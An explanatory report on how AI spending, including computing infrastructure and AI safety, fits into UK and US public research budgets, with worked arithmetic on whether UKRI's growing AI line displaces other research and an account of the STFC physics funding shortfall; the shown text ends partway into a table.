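# AI computing infrastructure and AI safety in national research budgets

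## How research budgets are set and what counts as AI spending

Governments fund much of the research that universities and public laboratories do, and some that companies do. A country's research budget is all of its public money for research and development, whichever ministry or agency spends it. In recent years, many governments have begun to reserve part of that budget for artificial intelligence (AI), or to label part of it as AI. This part, an AI line, may pay for research on AI itself, shared clusters of specialised chips, work on keeping AI systems under control, or a chemist's use of machine learning.

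Scientists in other fields have reason to care about AI spending when the total research budget grows slowly or not at all. If a government raises the total to pay for AI, other fields lose no funding. If AI spending grows within a fixed total, other research spending has to shrink, and that loss is displacement if it would not have happened otherwise. Telling the two cases apart takes some knowledge of how money gets from a finance ministry to a laboratory and what officials count as AI.

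### From the treasury to the laboratory

Britain sets its research budget for several years at a time, in a spending review. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, describes the process in *How we're funded and how we allocate our funding*. UKRI consults its councils and makes a recommendation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turns this into a proposal, and the Treasury advises on it. The Cabinet then decides and can attach conditions, including ringfences, which stop a ministry from using the money for anything else.

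In the 2025 review, DSIT received £58.5 billion for the four years from 2026–27, of which it passes £38.6 billion to UKRI. DSIT (2025) lists other recipients, including European Union research programmes, the national academies, the weather service and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. UKRI splits its share among seven research councils, each covering a group of disciplines; Research England, which funds English universities; Innovate UK, which funds companies; and programmes that cut across them all.

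The science minister makes the final decision on that split, but does not choose individual projects. UKRI's *2025-26 budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* (2025) explains that under the UK's Haldane principle, researchers judge each other's proposals without government involvement. A minister can therefore create a budget line for AI and set its size, but not choose which AI grants it funds.

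The United States sets federal research spending through separate decisions about defence, health, energy, space and other areas, not by dividing a single research budget. Most federal research serves the mission of the agency that pays for it. Five agencies would have received about 92 per cent of the $181.4 billion that the president requested for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*.

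Each year, the president sends Congress a budget request, the House and Senate appropriations committees each write a bill, Congress passes an act, and the agency plans how to spend the money. The request can differ from the final amount by billions of dollars, so it is not a reliable measure of spending. For the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research outside medicine, the 2026 request was $3.9 billion, while the House committee's bill had $7.0 billion and the Senate committee's $9.0 billion, compared with $9.06 billion the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The same report says that Congress missed its deadline and funded the agency at the previous level until the end of January 2026. A full-year act followed. For 2027, the White House has again requested a cut of more than half, to $4 billion,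 according to George Mason University.

Congress divides NSF's money among six accounts, not by subject. Committees give more detailed instructions in the reports that accompany their bills. For 2026, the Senate committee directed NSF to spend at least as much on AI as in 2024, while the House committee expressed support without setting an amount. A U.S. budget line for AI may therefore be only a sentence in a committee report or a tag in an agency's plan.

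Research money that Congress approves does not always reach laboratories. For 2025, Congress gave NSF $234 million to build large facilities and designated it as emergency funding, but the president rejected the designation and NSF lost the money. At a 2026 hearing, lawmakers asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). The hearing also covered a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which proposals get federal money. The rule would remove the separation between politicians and funding decisions that the Haldane principle protects in Britain.

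### What the money buys, and what a government can cut quickly

A university gets public research money in two main ways. A block grant goes to the institution as a whole, mostly by formula, and the university decides which research to spend it on. In England, the formula is based on the quality and volume of past research and the cost of the subject. A competitive grant goes to a particular project after expert review. British research councils pay at most 80 per cent of a project's full cost, and universities can use their block grants for the remainder, as UKRI's *Dual support funding for research and innovation* explains. For a new AI project with a full cost of £10 million, a university must therefore find at least £2 million elsewhere, and no budget records that money as AI spending.

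UKRI's spending in 2022–23 shows the rough proportions. The last column is an interpretation of how UKRI's funding works, not an official classification.

| Type of funding | 2022–23 | What makes a quick cut hard |
|---|---|---|
| Block grants to English universities | £2,204m (26%) | A commitment in law to keep a balance with project grants |
| Research and development grants | £1,514m (18%) | Awards already made; future rounds are open |
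| Institutes, centres and facilities | £1,340m (16%) | Funding cycles of five years or more |
| Infrastructure, from laboratory equipment to major facilities | £1,120m (13%) | Contracts, once building has begun |
| International partnerships | £580m (7%) | Agreements with other countries |

Spending on facilities divides into capital costs, which cover building or buying them, and running costs, which cover staff, electricity and repairs. NSF pays for the construction of its largest facilities from a separate account, but it pays for their design and operation from its main research account, which also funds grants. A new supercomputer built this way therefore competes with grants for funding once it opens. In the 2026 request, $201 million of the $251 million for construction was for a single computing facility led from the University of Texas. The same request would have cut the main research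 account by 58 per cent.

International subscriptions are the fees a country pays to belong to shared laboratories and programmes. DSIT has set aside £8.7 billion over four years for EU programmes, more than seven times what it plans to spend on its own agency for high-risk research, though it says the exact annual cost may change. Contracts can be as hard to change as subscriptions. The weather service's budget rises from £327 million to £456 million in 2027–28 and then falls, because a payment on its new supercomputer is due that year.

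UKRI has little room to change its spending within any one year. When 2025–26 began, nearly all of its budget for that year had already been legally committed, published in funding calls or announced by ministers. It may not overspend, and it may underspend by no more than 1 per cent. If a new priority arrives mid-period without new money, the obvious place to find savings is in funds not yet promised to anyone, such as those for the next round of competitive grants, the next intake of doctoral students or equipment not yet ordered. Cuts therefore tend to affect people who have not yet applied, who are also the least likely to notice the loss.

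American committees have a similar effect when they set minimum spending levels. For 2026 the Senate committee rejected a proposal to close one of the two detectors of LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, and directed NSF to spend at least $49 million on running both. Protecting an item makes any cuts fall more heavily on research that no committee has named. Most commitments expire over four or five years, so a government that is willing to wait can still move a lot of money.

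Inflation also reduces what research budgets can buy. A budget that is flat in cash loses buying power as prices rise, while one that is flat in real terms rises with prices. If prices rise by 2.5 per cent a year, a budget held at £100 million in cash buys after four years what about £91 million bought at the start. For example, NSF's regular funding, measured in constant 2023 dollars, peaked at $9.5 billion in 2020 and has fallen every year since. In 2025 it was only $195 million above its 2003 level. In Britain, the Campaign for Science and Engineering, an advocacy group, describes UKRI's new settlement for curiosity-driven research, in which researchers choose their own questions, as roughly flat in cash. Such losses would occur even without an AI budget line, so they count as displacement only if the government would otherwise have used the AI money to offset them.

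### Four kinds of AI spending

"AI spending" usually lumps together four activities that buy different things.

Research on AI is the most straightforward to count. The American count comes from a federal coordinating programme called Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD). Agencies report their computing research to NITRD in twelve categories, one of which is AI. NITRD's examples of AI research include general methods for machine vision, machine learning, algorithms for processing language, and chips designed for neural networks.

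Computing infrastructure has its own budget category, and most of it does not count as AI spending. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) estimates that US federal agencies put $1.89 billion into large computers and the software that runs on them in 2025, of which the agencies classed only $230 million as AI-related. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* similarly lists £1.58 billion over four years for AI and, separately, £750 million for a national supercomputing service in Edinburgh. The separation makes sense because the same machine can train a language model one week and run a climate simulation the next. But it means that a headline AI figure may include or leave out the most expensive thing AI researchers use, depending on who compiled it.

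Spending on AI safety research, meaning work on testing, understanding and controlling AI systems so that they do not cause serious harm, is harder to find. NITRD includes research on making systems interpretable and controllable in its AI category, but does not report a separate figure for it. The dedicated budget lines are small. Britain's AI Security Institute has £60 million a year, outside UKRI's budget. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has $11 million. NIST, the federal standards agency that houses the centre, plans to raise this to $28 million in 2027 (*Budget Updates and Discussion*, 2026). NIST justifies the increase by citing the adoption of American AI and its dominance over foreign competitors, so the whole amount should not be counted as safety research.

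The fourth kind of spending is the use of AI in other sciences, which can add more to a total than the others. The US National Institutes of Health, the federal funder of medical research, reported $290 million of core AI research for 2024 and a further $980 million as the AI-relevant part of other work. More than half of that $980 million was for managing and analysing large datasets. The agency accounts for 58 per cent of all federal AI research counted outside the AI category.

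It is hard to tell whether spending on AI within other sciences displaces other research. A grant for AI in cancer biology may pay the same biologist to study the same tumours with a new tool, or it may fund the biologist's existing work, redescribed to qualify for an AI budget line. In both cases the AI total rises by the full value of the grant, while cancer research loses little or nothing. Spending on a new cluster of chips does not overlap with cancer research in this way, because the money goes to a supplier and the biologist gets at most some time on the machine.

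### Why the totals disagree

Overlap between categories is the biggest problem in counting AI spending. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* combines research, education and computing in a single AI figure, and notes in a footnote that the money may overlap with other topics and programmes. A robotics grant can count as AI in one table and as advanced manufacturing in another, so adding the two tables counts it twice. The counting method can also determine whether funding appears to rise or fall. By NSF's count, its AI funding would have risen by 3 per cent between 2024 and the 2026 request, but by NITRD's count it would have fallen by 37 per cent.

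The federal count also changes after it is first published. NITRD first put AI research in 2024 at $2.98 billion, plus a little supplementary money. Its 2026 edition gives $3.91 billion for the same year, about 30 per cent more. Some of the increase must reflect better information, since the first figure rested on budgets and the second on final amounts, but the revision is larger than most of the annual changes that people argue about. NITRD's "nondefense" label for the series is also unreliable, because the AI column matches the all-agency total in the NITRD supplement for 2025, which includes the Department of Defense and its research agency, DARPA.

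Some AI spending never passes through a research budget. The Pentagon has requested $4.2 billion for its own AI computing in 2027, under procurement, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. That is about as much as the total federal AI research count for 2025. The request relies entirely on reconciliation, a procedure outside the annual appropriations. Reconciliation needs only a simple majority in Congress, according to the White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026). The federal AI research count also omits classified programmes, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*.

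Other sums reported in the news are not actual funding. In American law, an authorisation permits Congress to provide up to a certain amount, but only an appropriation provides it. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $17.8 billion for NSF in 2026, but the more generous of the two committee bills for that year included only about half that amount. An announcement is weaker than an authorisation. When Kratsios pledged $5 billion for AI in science in 2026, he said that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. By that description, the pledge relabels existing money and does not add to the research budget.

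British figures have fewer of these problems, because the government usually pays a settlement once it is made. However, UKRI reorganised its whole budget in 2026 around purposes such as curiosity-driven research and support for companies, and it warns that the new figures cannot be compared directly with the old ones. The Campaign for Science and Engineering could not tell whether a fall in one university funding line was a real cut or a transfer to another heading. Readers who want to know what the AI line replaced likewise have no directly comparable earlier figures.

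### The $32 billion target

The best-known funding benchmark for public AI research illustrates most of these difficulties. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018, urged the federal government to double its spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* gives a starting point of just under $1 billion in 2020. The commission chose the $32 billion target to bring AI research spending close to federal spending on biomedical research, rather than by adding up the funding needs of specific projects.

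Congress never adopted the $32 billion figure, which was a recommendation rather than promised funding. The National AI Initiative Act, which Congress had just passed, aimed for a little more than $1 billion across three agencies in 2021, with modest increases after that (Peterson, 2021, *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*). The recommendation was several times more ambitious than anything legislators had in mind.

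Later writers have measured the shortfall. SCSP (2024), the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that favours much higher spending, put federal AI research at roughly $3 billion and complained that poor reporting made it hard to track. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, has roughly $3.3 billion of non-defence research for 2025. That is also the amount in the president's request for 2025, which included defence. NITRD's newer estimates allow a cleaner comparison:

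| Federal AI research, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) | 2026 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI | 2.24 | 2.36 | 1.83 |
| AI-relevant part of other computing research | 1.67 | 1.83 | 0.99 |
| Total | 3.91 | 4.19 | 2.82 |
| Total without the defence department | 3.11 | 3.34 | 2.19 |

The CSIS figure is about right, but only because its errors cancel out. The count for 2025 grew after the request, and removing defence brings it back to $3.34 billion, roughly a tenth of what the commission wanted for the following year. The 2026 column is a less reliable guide to spending because it shows what the president requested in spring 2025, and NITRD notes that actual spending on high-priority computing research tends to exceed requests. Both committees also went far beyond the president's request for NSF, so the real figure for 2026 is probably well above $2.19 billion.

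Federal AI spending falls short of the target under any plausible count. All the federal computing research that NITRD tracks, including networks, cybersecurity, supercomputers, robotics and the military's share, came to an estimated $11.6 billion in 2025, about a third of the target for AI alone. Claims that an agency's AI spending rose or fell by a few per cent in a given year are less certain than this shortfall, because revisions and changes of definition have moved the same totals by ten times as much.

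## The arithmetic of a growing AI line in a flat budget

When an AI line grows faster than the budget that contains it, the rest of the budget has to grow more slowly. The size of the effect depends heavily on the AI line's initial share. Suppose a funder has a flat budget of £1,000 million a year and spends £50 million of it on AI. If the AI line doubles, the other £950 million falls to £900 million, a loss of 5.3 per cent. If the AI line had started at £10 million, doubling it would have cut the rest of the budget by only 1 per cent.

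### The formula

Let *g* be the growth of the total budget over some period, so that *g* is 0.08 if the budget grows by 8 per cent. The AI line starts as a share *s* of the total and grows by *a*. If the total starts at 1, other research starts at 1 − *s*. By the end the total is 1 + *g*, the AI line is *s*(1 + *a*), and other research gets the difference. Dividing that difference by the starting amount gives the number by which the money for other research has multiplied:

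[(1 + g) − s(1 + a)] / (1 − s)

In the example, *g* is 0, *s* is 0.05 and *a* is 1, which gives 0.90 / 0.95, or 0.947. If prices rise by *p* over the same period, dividing the result by 1 + *p* gives the change in what the money can buy.

Other research loses no cash as long as *g* is at least *s* × *a*, which only means that the increase in the total covers the increase in the AI line. Keeping its buying power takes more:

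g ≥ s × a + (1 − s) × p

The right-hand side is an average of AI growth and price growth, weighted by their shares of the budget. If the budget is flat in real terms, *g* equals *p*, and the condition holds only if *a* is no greater than *p*. Any growth of the AI line beyond inflation then requires real-terms cuts elsewhere in the budget.

Each doubling of the AI line also cuts other research more deeply than the last. If the total budget is flat in real terms, doubling the AI line in real terms cuts funding for other research by 1 per cent if the line starts at 1 per cent of the total, by 11 per cent if it starts at 10 per cent, and by 25 per cent if it starts at 20 per cent.

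### UKRI's budget from 2026 to 2030

UKRI's allocation tables give every number in the formula except the inflation rate. The total budget rises by 8.3 per cent, from £9,220 million in 2026–27 to £9,986 million in 2029–30. Over the same period, AI programmes under the heading for government and societal priorities rise from £143 million to £397 million, and support for AI companies rises from £101 million to £127 million. Together, they rise from £244 million, or 2.6 per cent of the total budget, to £524 million. This £280 million rise is 37 per cent of the cash increase in the total budget.

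For inflation, UKRI's account of its cuts to physics and astronomy gives the Treasury's assumption in the 2025 spending review, 1.88 per cent a year. That compounds to 5.7 per cent over three years. The formula then gives:

[1.0831 − 0.0265 × 2.1475] / 0.9735 = 1.054

1.054 / 1.057 = 0.997

Funding for everything outside the AI line therefore rises by 5.4 per cent in cash, from £8,976 million to £9,462 million, but loses about 0.3 per cent of its buying power. Keeping up with prices would have taken £9,492 million, which is £30 million more. The AI line could have grown to £494 million, slightly more than double, without other research losing buying power.

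A shortfall of this size is well within the margin of error. UKRI may underspend by 1 per cent in a year, more than three times the shortfall, and DSIT calls its published figures a guide because it intends to move money between years and programmes.

The squeeze comes late in the period, which a comparison of the first and last years also does not show. UKRI's total grows by 2.1 per cent in real terms in 2027–28 and then by only 0.3 per cent over the following two years combined. The Campaign for Science and Engineering likewise described the later years as broadly flat in real terms. UKRI plans to spend about £1.58 billion on the AI line over the four years, which leaves about £37.0 billion for other research. That is nearly £80 million more than other research would need to hold its 2026–27 buying power throughout, although it ends the period slightly below that level.

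The later years are less favourable to other research. Subtracting the first and last years from the four-year AI total leaves £812 million for 2027–28 and 2028–29. If the AI line rises every year, it can be no more than about £406 million in 2027–28. Other research must then lose at least 0.7 per cent of its buying power between that year and 2029–30, when AI has 5.2 per cent of the budget. If AI spending then doubled again in real terms and the total budget did not grow in real terms, other research would lose 5.5 per cent of its buying power.

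The result also depends on the starting year. A comparison that starts in 2026–27 leaves out that year's 4.6 per cent rise in UKRI's budget, noted in Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade*. Compared with 2025–26, when the budget was £8,811 million, other research gains in real terms by 2029–30 unless the AI line was below about £28 million in 2025–26. If the line was already £244 million that year, the gain is 2.5 per cent.

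Nobody outside UKRI can say which is closer, because the new headings do not match the old ones. Some of the 4.6 per cent rise may also be existing work transferred from DSIT rather than new money, because the 2025–26 figure leaves out a few programmes that the ministry then managed itself.

### What counts as AI, and how fast prices rise

UKRI's separate line for large-scale computing, which pays for the Edinburgh supercomputer, falls from £240 million to £135 million over the same three years. UKRI treats this line as support for the growth sectors in general.

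Counting spending on the computer as AI reverses the result. The AI line then rises from £484 million to £659 million, an increase of 36 per cent instead of 115 per cent. Everything else rises from £8,736 million to £9,327 million, which is 6.8 per cent in cash and about 1 per cent in real terms. No laboratory's funding changes, but the computer's falling bill no longer counts as a loss to other science.

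Moving an item into the AI line raises the measured growth of other research if the item was growing more slowly than other research, and lowers it if the item was growing faster. Moving a large capital project can therefore lower that growth if the project's bills start during the years chosen for comparison, or raise it if they end during those years.

Neither treatment of the Edinburgh machine is quite right, because it will run both AI and other work. If a quarter of the line counts as AI in both years, other research neither gains nor loses. American agencies classed about 12 per cent of their spending on large computers in 2025 as AI-related. At that share, other research in Britain would lose less than 0.2 per cent.

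The inflation assumption matters at least as much as the definition. Real-terms comparisons of public spending normally use the GDP deflator, a measure of the prices of everything the economy produces. In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, predicted that the deflator would rise by 2.1 per cent in 2027, 1.9 per cent in 2028 and 1.8 per cent in 2029, according to figures reproduced by CIH, the professional body for housing. These forecasts are close to the Treasury's figure.

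Energy prices have since jumped. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) forecasts that consumer prices will rise by 3.5 per cent in 2027, up from the 2 per cent forecast in March, before inflation returns to 2 per cent in 2028. The table shows the real change in funding for other research under each set of prices. The last row assumes that inflation stays at 2 per cent in 2029.

| Price assumption | AI line only | AI line plus large-scale computing |
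|---|---|---|
| Treasury, 1.88% a year | −0.3% | +1.0% |
| GDP deflator, November 2025 forecast | −0.5% | +0.8% |
| Consumer prices, October 2026 forecast | −2.1% | −0.9% |

Consumer price inflation probably overstates the rise in laboratories' costs. It includes imported fuel, while much of a research budget goes on salaries, and the OBR has raised its forecast for wage growth in 2027 by only about three-quarters of a percentage point since March. Even so, other research loses in real terms if prices rise by more than about 1.8 per cent a year under the narrow definition, or about 2.2 per cent under the broad one. The OBR puts the chance of consumer price inflation below 2.5 per cent in 2027 at only one in five. A small real loss for other research by 2029–30 looks more likely than a small gain, even with the supercomputer counted as AI.

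Growth in AI work outside the AI line would, by contrast, increase the shortfall for non-AI research. UKRI says in its AI strategy that the £1.6 billion aimed at the AI sector is only part of its AI investment, and that it expects AI use to increase across all its programmes and councils. "Other research" therefore contains an unknown amount of AI, which is probably growing. If AI's share of that category rose by one percentage point by 2029–30, non-AI research would have about £95 million less, three times the original shortfall. It is unclear how much of that would be a real loss, as with AI grants to cancer biologists.

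The result also depends on which total is used. If the total covers every organisation in DSIT's published plans, and the AI Security Institute's flat £60 million counts as AI, other research loses 0.2 per cent in real terms instead of 0.3. Those plans leave out £3.1 billion that DSIT had not yet allocated. Spending any of it on AI would not change the result for other research, but about £25 million more for work outside AI in 2029–30 would cancel the loss.

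### Gains and losses behind the average

UKRI's tables show that the average loss of 0.3 per cent is spread very unevenly across fields. The last column of the table below compares the 2029–30 budget with the sum that would have matched inflation at the Treasury's rate. The figures for company support are the total minus the other headings.

| £ million | 2026–27 | 2029–30 | Real change | Above or below inflation |
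|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI line | 244 | 524 | +103% | +266 |
| Curiosity-driven research | 3,653 | 3,638 | −5.8% | −225 |
| Government and societal priorities, without AI | 1,781 | 1,779 | −5.5% | −104 |
| Support for companies, without AI | 1,538 | 1,818 | +11.8% | +192 |
| Talent, infrastructure, institutes and subscriptions | 2,004 | 2,227 | +5.1% | +108 |
| Total | 9,220 | 9,986 | +2.4% | +236 |

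AI gains the most, but support for companies in other sectors gains almost three-quarters as much, so either increase could explain the squeeze on curiosity-driven research. The average change is near zero because the gains for companies and infrastructure offset the losses for curiosity-driven research.

The £225 million loss in curiosity-driven research funding is partly an accounting change. UKRI attributes the dip between 2026–27 and 2027–28 to its moving some funds to other headings. The Campaign for Science and Engineering notes that core block grants to English universities are due to grow with expected inflation, while the wider budget line that contains them falls in 2027–28 and does not fully recover.

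More detail came out only in November 2026. *A suite of changes to Research England funding, unpacked* (Salmon and Coe, 2026) reports reforms from 2027–28 to the capital fund for universities and to smaller funds for purposes such as research culture. UKRI plans to use the capital fund for maintaining existing facilities, and to make universities compete for money to buy new equipment. A university could therefore lose money under one heading and may or may not win it back under another.

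Transfers of this kind make the 5.8 per cent hard to interpret, but they do not affect the overall 0.3 per cent. Both headings are outside the AI line, so moving money between them does not change the total for other research.

The heading for government and societal priorities grows from £1,924 million to £2,176 million. *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas*, in Times Higher Education, contrasts this rise with the broadly flat sum for curiosity-driven research. The AI programmes under the heading grow by £254 million, slightly more than the heading's whole increase of £252 million, so everything else under it is flat in cash and loses 5.5 per cent in real terms. The AI growth looks trivial against UKRI's whole budget, but it takes up all the new money under this heading. If the supercomputer counts as AI, however, the rest of the heading gains about 0.9 per cent.

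Targeted funding for life sciences under this heading falls from £286 million to £234 million, a cut of 23 per cent in real terms. AI is not the only place that money could have gone, because funding for the growth sectors other than AI and life sciences rises from £506 million to £627 million. The life sciences line also excludes much of UKRI's biomedical research, which research councils fund through grants for projects that scientists propose. A separate line for wider priorities, outside the growth sectors, falls by more in cash, from £651 million to £510 million. The Campaign for Science and Engineering presumes that existing commitments there are ending and that UKRI is shifting the money towards the growth sectors.

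AI's share of the whole heading's annual budget more than doubles, from 7 to 18 per cent. The same analysis gives the rise as 15 to 32 per cent, but those figures are AI's shares of the money for growth sectors.

### Why the sums do not give the cause

The formula gives the same answer whether UKRI took the AI money from other research or the Treasury added it because ministers wanted to spend more on AI. In the second case, the budget would have been smaller without the new AI programmes, and other research would have been no better off. A table of allocations cannot show whether AI spending displaced other research, because it does not show what the budget would have been without the AI programmes.

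By 2029–30 the AI line is £266 million larger than if it had only kept up with prices, while other research is £30 million short of keeping up. If about a ninth of that £266 million would otherwise have gone to other research, the overall fall would not have occurred, so all of it counts as displacement. That is a small share, and it would be surprising if UKRI would have given other research less. If the full £266 million would have gone there, other research would have gained £236 million in real terms, or 2.5 per cent. The calculation is much less informative about a single field, because that field's loss may have nothing to do with the causes of the average fall.

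Some falls have explanations that do not involve AI. The budget of the government's Office for Life Sciences drops from £264 million in 2026–27 to £146 million in 2029–30. DSIT says this is because a large health study will have finished recruiting participants. UKRI attributes the fall in physics and astronomy funding to energy bills, labour costs, exchange rates and earlier growth in the responsible council's activities and workforce. Even without an AI line, a budget that looks flat can force cuts when costs rise faster than the Treasury assumed. But the physics and astronomy explanation is UKRI's account of its own decisions, and rising costs do not explain why it chose to put new money into AI instead of covering those costs.

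Defence may soon take more money from other research than AI does. Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, describes a 1 per cent cut to all departments' capital budgets over four years. The October 2026 Budget added another 1 per cent cut from 2027–28 to 2029–30. Research counts as capital spending in the national accounts. Coe expects the ministry that has absorbed DSIT to lose around £1 billion in total. UKRI receives most of the ministry's capital money, but the government has not yet decided how much of the cut UKRI will bear.

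If UKRI's budget for 2029–30 fell by the full 2 per cent, UKRI would lose about £200 million, nearly seven times the shortfall calculated above. With the 2026–27 figures unchanged and prices rising at the Treasury's rate, the real loss to other research would grow from 0.3 per cent to 2.3 per cent if the AI line took its share of the cut, and to 2.4 per cent if UKRI protected the AI line from it.

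## How the United Kingdom moved research money towards AI

UKRI published the allocations behind these sums on 17 December 2025, as part of the biggest change to its funding since the government created it. It previously set out its budget mainly by research council, and so roughly by discipline. Since April 2026 it has divided the money by purpose, under four headings that it calls buckets. Three cover curiosity-driven research, government and societal priorities, and support for companies. The fourth pays for what serves all three, such as training, institutes and shared equipment.

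Over four years, the councils keep £3.3 billion of UKRI's £38.6 billion in their own budgets for projects that researchers propose. Most money for chosen subjects now goes through cross-council programmes, each run by one senior official. Charlotte Deane, who heads the engineering and physical sciences council, runs the AI programme. The councils still hand out most of this money, but UKRI's centre now sets the size of the AI programme. Previously, each council made its own choices about AI.

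Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, used AI as an example when he defended the change to MPs on 3 February 2026. He said in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that nearly every council, including the arts and humanities council, had been paying for its own AI work. Some of that work overlapped, and nobody was responsible for all of it. Liz Kendall, the science secretary at the time, described the aim in UKRI's announcement as "doing fewer things better". Jon Butterworth, a particle physicist at University College London, strongly criticised what followed but thought the new system might be more transparent. He objected to losing the old system before anybody understood its replacement.

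AI received £1.58 billion over the four years, more than any other sector in the government's industrial strategy. The life sciences came second with £1.51 billion, not counting the £907 million that the councils for biology and medicine have for projects that researchers propose.

Chapman also told the committee that the reform had barely changed how UKRI's money was split between purposes. He estimated that before the reform about half had gone to curiosity-driven research, and a quarter each to government priorities and to companies. UKRI's *Explanatory note* to its chart of the old and new budgets puts curiosity-driven research at 50.6 per cent in 2026–27, once the fourth heading is shared out in proportion. The same calculation for 2029–30 gives 46.9 per cent. UKRI's transfers between headings account for some of the drop, but Chapman's description fits the first year of the settlement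 better than the last.

### What the £1.6 billion is meant to buy

UKRI published its AI strategy on 19 February 2026. It has six priority areas: developing the technology, using AI in other sciences, training people, spreading AI through companies and public services, making AI trustworthy, and providing data and computing. In the first area, UKRI picks out kinds of AI in which it thinks Britain could lead, including systems that can explain their answers, software agents, models that run on small devices, and models that do less harm to the environment. The list does not include training the largest general-purpose models, though UKRI hopes to attract the companies that do it.

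Of the £1.6 billion, £1,133 million is for research programmes and £452 million for supporting companies. UKRI names three large items that the strategy will help to deliver:

| Item | Amount | First announced |
|---|---|---|
| AI for scientific discovery, starting with drugs and treatments | up to £137m | November 2025 |
| Cloud computing for the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing for researchers | up to £250m | July 2025 |
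| Upgrade of DAWN, a supercomputer in Cambridge | £36m | January 2026 |

None of these was new in February. If all three come out of the £1.6 billion, they use up to 27 per cent of it. *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research*, from the university group SES, describes a smaller example, a £60 million commitment to AI research that includes new laboratories, two of them with SES members in leading roles. That would still leave about £1.1 billion for which the strategy gives aims, including research on safety, but no amounts.

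UKRI's aims are hard to test because it wants "measurable" economic returns and productivity gains by 2031 but does not say how large they should be. It promised a delivery plan, which could include both the amounts and the targets.

According to the government's press release for the strategy, *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, the £1.6 billion includes work that UKRI will do on behalf of DSIT, and this part of the total could change as plans develop. UKRI may therefore have had less freedom over the AI money than its place in UKRI's budget suggests, since a ministry that funds a particular AI project would normally expect the money to be spent on that project.

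### A shortfall at the physics council

The dispute over AI's effect on other fields has mostly concerned the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC). The STFC runs national laboratories and large machines, including the Diamond Light Source, which produces intense X-rays, mostly for biologists, chemists and materials scientists. It pays Britain's subscriptions to international laboratories such as CERN, the European centre for particle physics. It also gives universities grants for particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics, the fields at the centre of the dispute.

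This combination puts the grants at risk whenever the laboratories cost more than planned. Butterworth, who sat on STFC's advisory council until March 2025, told MPs that university grants make up about 15 per cent of the budget they share with the laboratories and facilities. If the other 85 per cent becomes 5 per cent more expensive and the total stays fixed, the grants have to shrink by 28 per cent.

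Michele Dougherty told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 4 March 2026 that, after taking charge of STFC in January 2025, she learned it was heading for a shortfall of £100 million to £150 million (*Oral evidence*, 2026). STFC's new grants for 2025–26 were already worth 15 per cent less in cash. After UKRI settled its four-year budget in December 2025, the estimated shortfall became £162 million a year by 2029–30.

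Researchers learned the scale of the problem in January 2026, when STFC asked project leaders what they would do with 20, 40 or 60 per cent less money, according to Rathbone (2026), in *What is happening with UKRI funding and the STFC cuts?*, an analysis for the Campaign for Science and Engineering. Dougherty warned that in the worst case the grant budget could fall to 70 per cent of its 2024–25 level. She later told MPs that she had rushed the message out because a member of staff had leaked her internal slides to the press.

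The medical, biology and engineering councils also paused some of their grant schemes in the same weeks, which made it look as if UKRI was cutting everywhere. Chapman told MPs that no council's budget for researchers' own proposals was falling, and the published allocations confirm this in cash terms. He said the biology council would pause for a few weeks while it moved to accepting applications all year round, and the medical council would reopen by early summer. A pause of several months can still end the career of a researcher whose contract ends during it.

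Theoretical particle physics suffered the most immediate damage. Institutions around the world give candidates for postdoctoral jobs until 31 January to accept an offer, and STFC did not issue its grants in time. Simon Williams, a postdoctoral researcher at Durham University, told the committee that the field had gone from about 30 new posts a year to none. UKRI later funded about 20 posts and admitted a mistake, which it attributed partly to the work of introducing the new budget system. The reorganisation therefore harmed the field through a missed deadline rather than a transfer of money to AI.

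### What Parliament found

At the February hearing, Chapman denied that UKRI was making any cuts. He said STFC's budget was flat while its costs were rising, so it had to spend less than it otherwise would have. Rathbone called the distinction semantics. It makes no difference to a research group that loses two posts, but it matters for the argument about AI, because a council can run short of money even if nobody takes money away from it.

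Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, wrote to ministers and UKRI on 12 March with 12 questions. She asked whether poor governance or a deliberate decision to give physics a lower priority had caused the crisis, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Chair to Minister for Science, Innovation, Research and Nuclear* (2026). Onwurah (2026) also asked whether the government would commission a full, independent audit. Vallance (2026), the science minister at the time, replied jointly with Chapman a week later. They rejected the word "failure", pointed to the National Audit Office's regular scrutiny and did not agree to a separate audit.

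The committee handled the matter as a non-inquiry session (Beyond the Vote, 2026). It has recorded its concerns in hearings and letters but has not formally ruled on who was to blame. Its pressure probably affected the outcome. In a further letter in April, Vallance (2026) and Chapman promised that the number of postdoctoral researchers in particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics would not fall below its 2025–26 level.

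That promise meant less than it seemed to, because 2025–26 was the year of the 15 per cent cut. According to the same letter, the cut meant that new particle theory grants in 2025 would have paid for 25 posts, down from 41 in the main 2022 round.

### The decisions of July 2026

UKRI announced the outcome in July. The table gives STFC's costs in cash terms. The last column compares 2029–30 with 2024–25 to show how the choice of starting year affects the comparison, since UKRI's own percentages all start from 2025–26.

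| £ million | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2029–30 (forecast) | Change from 2025–26 | Change from 2024–25 |
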